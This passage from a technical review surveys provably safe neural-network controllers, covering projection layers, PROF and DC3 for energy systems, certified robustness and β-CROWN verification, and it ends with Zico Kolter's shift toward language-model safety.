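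A stricter method would have set interval limits on every entry of the matrix of derivatives, giving a polytopic description that provably contains the nonlinear system. The quadrotor has twelve entries that vary, so this description would have 2¹² = 4,096 corner matrices, each with its own inequality. They can be compressed into one norm bound, but that bound can be very loose. Donti and colleagues chose the tighter bounds from the grid, and so gave up a complete proof for the two most realistic mechanical systems.

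All five systems are simulated, and none has more than six state variables. The microgrid's matrix C is random, so its results under attack do not reflect the disturbances a real grid would face.

### Nonlinearity as a disturbance

Urieli (2024), in *Non-Linear H∞ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, objects that the method assumes linear dynamics that do not change over time. He argues that this restricts the allowable actions and may leave a nonlinear system unstable. He proposes H-infinity guarantees for dynamics that a polynomial can approximate, with an adjustable γ to balance robustness against average performance. His workshop paper presents theory, and the experiments are still under way.

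The objection overstates the method's limits. The polytopic version allows A and B to change over time, and the disturbance can include nonlinear terms, as it does for the cart-pole and the quadrotor. But Urieli is right about the drawback. Suppose the true dynamics are ẋ = x − x³ + u and the state stays within 0.7 of zero. The cubic term is then smaller than 0.5|x|, so the earlier scalar bound covers it, and at x = 0.7 the safe set requires u ≤ −1.4. But the cubic term helps to slow the system down, so u ≤ −0.71 would be enough. Because the bound accounts only for the term's size, the controller must brake about twice as hard as necessary. The bound grows over a wider region, and in systems with fewer actuators than state variables the matrix inequality may have no solution.

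### Training through a projection

Projection can also hinder learning. In the scalar example at x = 1, nominal outputs of −1, 0 and 5 all become −2. The derivative of the projected action with respect to the output is zero at these points, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to change the network. With several actions and one active constraint, the gradient loses only its component perpendicular to the boundary, but it loses more at a corner, where several constraints meet.

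In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of training with such a safeguard. One treats the projection as the network's last layer and differentiates through it, as Donti and colleagues do. The other treats it as part of the environment, so the algorithm has to learn its effects from experience. They prove that the best achievable performance is the same for both. For algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, the training updates are also identical.

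The approaches differ for algorithms with deterministic actions, which rely on a critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is. Differentiating through the projection always removes the signal. If the projection is part of the environment, the signal would also vanish with a perfect critic, which would rate all outputs that lead to the same safe action equally, but a real critic's errors can leave a usable slope.

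Their experiments with one such algorithm, TD3, fit this account. On a quadrotor task, the average return (higher is better) was −66 with the projection in the network and −49 with it in the environment. The corresponding returns were −51 and −34 on a navigation task, and −26 and −16 on a building's energy system. The network version did better only on a pendulum, and only slightly.

The remedy is to penalize the distance between the nominal output and the projected action, which restores a gradient towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues tested two ways to do this. One adds the penalty directly to the training loss, as Kolter and others had done in PROF, a controller for energy systems. The other, which they introduced, uses a second critic to predict future penalties. With the better of the two, the network version matched or beat the penalized environment version on all four tasks,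 though this comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, and returns varied widely between runs. The network version also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train, largely because it used a general-purpose solver, which the closed-form projection does not need.

Markgraf and colleagues did not test the 2021 controllers, but the same effect may appear in the table above. The planner beats PPO on all five systems without projection but loses on three of them with it, although it still knows the true dynamics. The planner depends on gradients through the projection, whereas PPO also varies its actions at random, which may help it recover the missing information. This evidence is weak because the two methods also had different training budgets.

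### Projection layers in 2026

Several controllers from 2026 build on HardNet, a general-purpose projection layer by Min and Azizan. Most aim for safety in a narrower sense than stability, requiring the state to stay inside a permitted region but not to converge to an equilibrium. A common tool is a barrier function h, which is non-negative inside the region. The controller must limit how fast h falls, and the allowed rate reaches zero at the region's edge. When the action enters the system's dynamics linearly, this condition is again a linear inequality on the action.

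In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid having to find a large safe region in advance by training a backup controller to return the system to a small region around an equilibrium, where a linear controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function provide the proof. At each step, they simulate the backup controller to derive constraints on the current action, then project the main network's output onto the set of actions that satisfy them. The constraints include motor limits, which rule out the arbitrarily large actions that the 2021 method permits.

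They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling that cut off the top of the loop. It stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. When they removed the projection after training, no episode was safe. When they trained without it and added it afterwards, every episode was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. So training through the projection was worthwhile on this task, despite any lost gradient. However, the proof assumes exactly known dynamics and no disturbance, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty that Donti and colleagues set out to handle.

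HardNet's fast formula for linear constraints also requires the rows of the constraint matrix to be linearly independent. Even an upper and a lower limit on the same motor violate this requirement. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead compute projections onto selected subsets of the constraints and keep the nearest one that satisfies all the constraints. They also learn how fast the barrier function may fall. In their own comparison, on a simulated robot among three obstacles, their controller had no violations, while HardNet violated constraints in about 3% of the tests. The problem did not meet HardNet's stated conditions.

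Both methods need a convex set of safe actions. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but cannot go straight ahead, the set is not convex, because averaging the two safe actions gives an unsafe one. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) divides a nonconvex set into convex pieces and trains a classifier to choose the piece onto which HardNet projects. A poor classifier can worsen performance but not safety, because every piece it can choose contains only safe actions. The tests cover only double integrators, systems like the cart with state p and v, and the guarantee requires a region that some controller can always keep the system inside.

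## 2021–2026: Kolter's later work on constraints, verification and language models

The projection in the 2021 controller works for any convex set of actions, including sets unrelated to a Lyapunov function. Kolter and his colleagues soon applied it to limits that engineers specify directly, such as a range of room temperatures or grid voltages. Other groups instead trained an ordinary neural network first and then looked for a proof of stability, in several cases with a verifier that builds partly on Kolter's work on image classifiers.

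### Heating a building and controlling solar inverters

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called PROF, for "projected feasibility". A neural network outputs a plan of actions for the next few time steps. An approximate model of the system and a forecast of outside influences, such as the weather, determine which plans keep the state within its limits. PROF projects the network's plan onto the set of these plans, carries out the first action and then plans again. Training passes gradients through the projection and penalizes the distance between the network's original actions and the projected ones.

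The first test used a simulation of a 600-square-metre space on the Carnegie Mellon campus. The controller chose the heating system's water temperature every 15 minutes, planning three hours ahead. It had to keep the space between 21.9 and 25.5 °C whenever people were there. The constraints came from a linear model with a typical error of 0.14 °C.

Over one winter, PROF used 4% less heating than Gnu-RL, an earlier learned controller. This is weak evidence of a saving, because the difference was smaller than the variation between PROF's five training runs. Training through the projection seems to have helped more, since a controller that projected its actions but ignored the projection in its training gradients used 8% more heating than PROF.

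The room still became too cold on some mornings, when even three hours of full heating could not bring it into the comfortable range. No plan then meets the limits, so the projection has no solution. The 2021 controller avoids this problem because the linear controller's action is always in the safe set, but PROF has no such fallback. Chen and colleagues suggest planning further ahead.

The second test used a standard model of a distribution grid with 37 nodes and 21 solar installations. Every second, the controller set the output of each inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. It had to waste as little solar power as possible while keeping every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. Here the linear model came with a bound on its error, and the researchers tightened the voltage limits to allow for that error. If the bound holds and the set is not empty, every projected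 action respects the true limits, even when the network is untrained.

PROF caused no voltage violations in a simulated week of 604,800 steps, while a standard rule based on local voltages broke the limits 22.3% of the time. The guarantee does not cover wasted power, but after one day of learning PROF came close to the best result possible under the linear model. PROF took about 13 milliseconds per decision. Optimizing with the true power-flow equations wasted less power but took 1.02 seconds per decision, too slow for a one-second time step.

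The voltage guarantee is also easier to obtain than a stability guarantee. In this model the voltages depend only on the power flows at that moment, so the guarantee doesn't require proving where a trajectory will end up.

### DC3: completing and correcting a solution

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) trains a network to solve many similar optimization problems quickly, but does not control a system over time. Many constraints in power engineering are not convex, and an exact projection can be slow, so DC3 replaces the projection with two steps, completion and correction.

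The network outputs only some of the variables. Completion solves the problem's equations for the rest, using Newton's method if there is no explicit formula. Correction uses gradient descent on the variables the network output to reduce any inequality violations, and adjusts the others so that the equations still hold. Training gradients can pass through both steps.

For example, suppose two generators must produce 10 units together and the second can produce at most 6. If the network outputs 3 for the first, completion assigns 7 to the second, which is 1 too many. Correction reduces the squared violation, (4 − y₁)², where y₁ is the first generator's output. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes the outputs to 3.2 and 6.8. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining violation, so after ten steps the second generator is still 0.11 above its limit, although the total stays at 10 throughout.

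DC3 therefore guarantees that the equations are satisfied, up to numerical accuracy, whenever completion finds a solution. For linear inequalities, correction provably converges to a valid point, but DC3 stops after a fixed number of steps (five or ten in the tests) and may not reach one. For other inequalities, Donti and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that training should make correction start close enough to a valid point to succeed.

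They tested DC3 on a convex quadratic problem and a non-convex variant, each with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. The third problem was finding the cheapest way to meet electricity demand on a 57-node grid. In the table, lower costs are better. Each solver's time is for one problem, assuming every problem has its own processor, while DC3's time is for the whole test set on one graphics processor.

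| Problem | Solver's cost | DC3's cost | Solver's time | DC3's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex quadratic | −15.05 | −13.46 | 0.002 s | 0.017 s |
| Non-convex variant | −11.59 | −10.66 | 0.121 s | 0.013 s |
| Power flow | 3.81 | 3.82 | 0.949 s | 0.089 s |

DC3's average violations were zero to two decimal places on all three problems. A plain network with penalties in its loss missed at least one equation by an average of 0.35 on the two synthetic problems. But on 3 of the 100 power-flow problems, DC3's cost was as much as 5.51% below the solver's, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight constraint violations. Researchers have continued to use DC3 as a baseline, for instance in *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025).

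### From image classifiers to β-CROWN

PROF and DC3 change a network's output to meet a constraint. Kolter also worked on proofs about networks without such corrections, starting with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to its pixels. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Wong and Kolter enclosed the possible outputs of each ReLU in a convex region. They used this to bound the effect of every allowed pixel change, and trained the network to classify correctly even in the worst case. On handwritten digits, their classifier provably had less than 5.8% test error when an attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range.

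Such bounds become loose in large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided them by adding random noise to many copies of an image and returning the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one label has probability p, above one half. Changing the image by a Euclidean distance r can reduce that probability to no less than

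Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p), so no smaller change can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 49% of the test images had a correct label that no change smaller than 0.5 could alter. In practice a program estimates p from samples, so each certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty.

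Kolter and six co-authors returned to deterministic bounds with *Beta-CROWN* (2021). The method became part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier bounds each nonlinear operation above and below with straight lines and combines these into a linear lower bound on the whole function. If that bound is positive throughout a box of inputs, so is the function. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem and tries again.

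A small example shows what α does. Suppose we want to prove that F(x) = ReLU(x) − ½x is never negative for x between −1 and 1. The line αx never rises above the ReLU for any α between 0 and 1, so αx − ½x is a lower bound on F. With α = 0, the bound falls to −0.5 at x = 1, which is too low to prove this. With α = ½, the bound is zero everywhere, which proves the claim.

When no choice of α is good enough, the verifier can split a neuron into an active case and an inactive one. In the active case x ≥ 0, so F(x) = ½x, but a lower bound computed over the whole interval is still −0.5. β-CROWN subtracts βx, with β ≥ 0. Because βx cannot be negative in this case, any lower bound on ½x − βx is also a lower bound on F, and setting β = ½ raises that bound to zero. The verifier can tune α and β by gradient steps, without solving a separate linear program for every case.

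### Training a controller first and verifying it afterwards

In control, the same question is whether the decrease condition holds at every state in a region. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, paired a learner with a falsifier. The learner adjusts the controller and V, and the falsifier searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. The process ends when the falsifier finds none. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, point out that this method does not ensure that the controller holds the system still at the intended equilibrium. Its convergence guarantee is therefore unsound.

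Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, designed the controller so that it always gives the correct action at the equilibrium. They used ReLU-type networks for the controller, the Lyapunov function V and the dynamics, which makes the violation of the decrease condition a piecewise linear function of the state. A mixed-integer program, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, can then find the largest violation exactly. If it is zero, the proof is complete; otherwise, the program provides a counterexample for training.

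They tried two approaches: adding these counterexamples to the training data, and differentiating through the program's solution, as OptNet does. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, training by differentiation took about 66 hours on average, while training with added counterexamples had not finished after five days. On a planar quadrotor with six variables, the neural controller recovered from 9,996 of 10,000 simulated starting states. A linear controller recovered from 8,078, partly because it did not account for the motors' limits.

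These proofs apply to a neural approximation of the dynamics. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the approximation was rough enough that V sometimes increased along trajectories of the original model. The simulated quadrotor still reached its target, but the proof does not guarantee that it would.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, instead verified the nonlinear equations directly. They also changed the condition to check. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box, then certified the largest level set inside it. Yang and colleagues require each state in the box to satisfy at least one of two conditions:

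- V falls fast enough and the next state is still in the box
- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the region they want to certify

For example, suppose two state variables both shrink by 10% at each step, and V is the squared distance from zero. Within the square where each variable runs from −1 to 1, the older method certifies only the disc of radius 1, which has area 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which has area 4.

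During training, Yang and colleagues searched for counterexamples using gradient steps that took little compute, and they ran the full verifier only at the end. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. The hardest case was a quadrotor that sensed its surroundings with six lidar rays and had to estimate its own state. It had eight variables, including the estimation errors, and took 8.9 hours.

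Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, the verifier associated with Kolter's β-CROWN paper. They cite that paper and thank Kolter for his feedback. But the procedure they describe splits the box of states rather than individual neurons, so it does not depend on the β terms. Dai and colleagues use mixed-integer programming instead of α,β-CROWN.

A verified controller needs no projection while it runs, and its designer does not have to start from a robust linear controller. But the proof applies only to the final weights, so further training requires a new proof, whereas projection keeps the guarantee throughout training. A mistake in the verification program can also invalidate the result. Yang and colleagues found that another group's program had skipped parts of the region for a six-variable aircraft model, and the corrected program could not complete the verification.

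### Verified systems in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues' 2025 method extended α,β-CROWN to continuous time, where the verifier must bound the product of V's gradient and the dynamics. It verified systems with two state variables in about four seconds or less, while an older solver took between two minutes and eleven hours. A cart-pole with four variables took 21 hours. For a six-variable quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that trajectories starting in a certain set never leave it. The method did not verify a system with 12 variables. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the decrease condition.

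Even the complete proofs leave out a small set around the equilibrium. Li and colleagues' design does not force V to be zero at the equilibrium, so some violations of the decrease condition near it are unavoidable. The proofs show that trajectories enter this set and stay there, which is weaker than convergence to the equilibrium.

The size of a verified system can also be misleading if the proof establishes a weaker property. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) verifies contraction, meaning that neighbouring trajectories move closer together, within a region for a quadrotor with ten state variables. In simulation, some trajectories left that region before returning, and the local check does not cover them while they are outside.

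Disturbances add another difficulty. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) considers a six-variable quadrotor in wind, but the wind can change its acceleration by at most 0.003, about 0.03% of gravity in metric units. The decrease condition may also fail within 0.12 of the equilibrium.

Simplified dynamics are also still used. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability benchmark in which a small ReLU network approximates the dynamics of a planar quadrotor. The benchmark's controllers were trained with the method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024).

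In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) combine verification with one of Kolter's earlier designs, using almost the same input-convex V as the 2019 dynamics model. This V is positive by construction, so they need to verify only that it decreases. The quadratic term makes that check a harder, non-convex problem, so they also test a version with absolute values. They apply the method to two small systems, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. They too exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, in their case because the decrease approaches zero there and is hard to verify numerically.

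### Kolter's move to language models

Kolter was still speaking about controllers in 2021, when he gave a workshop talk called *Enforcing Robustness for Neural Network Policies*. In control, a "policy" is the rule that chooses an action, but in the abstract of his 2025 talk *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, Kolter uses the word for rules about what an AI system may do, writing that developers increasingly need to "strictly enforce desired policies". By then he was chairing OpenAI's safety and security committee and advising Gray Swan AI, an AI security company.

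According to the abstract, attackers have traditionally been able to get around such rules and use language models for harmful purposes. Kolter points to progress in three areas: making models resist these attempts, building safety into the first stage of training, and preventing others from training on a model's outputs without permission. He does not mention proofs or certified bounds in the abstract, but that does not show whether he thinks provable guarantees could ever extend to language models.

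The control proofs depend on conditions that language models do not meet. A controller can measure or estimate the state, which is a short list of numbers, and the engineer can often bound the error in the dynamics and write the goal as an inequality. A conversation has no agreed state like this, nobody can usefully bound what a user will type next, and no formula separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

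Certificates for image classifiers do not transfer easily to language models either. A tiny change to a photograph should not change its label, but adding the word "not" to a request can rightly reverse the answer. Developers can still enforce narrow rules exactly. For example, a filter can guarantee that a model never prints a particular password as written, though the model could still spell it backwards.
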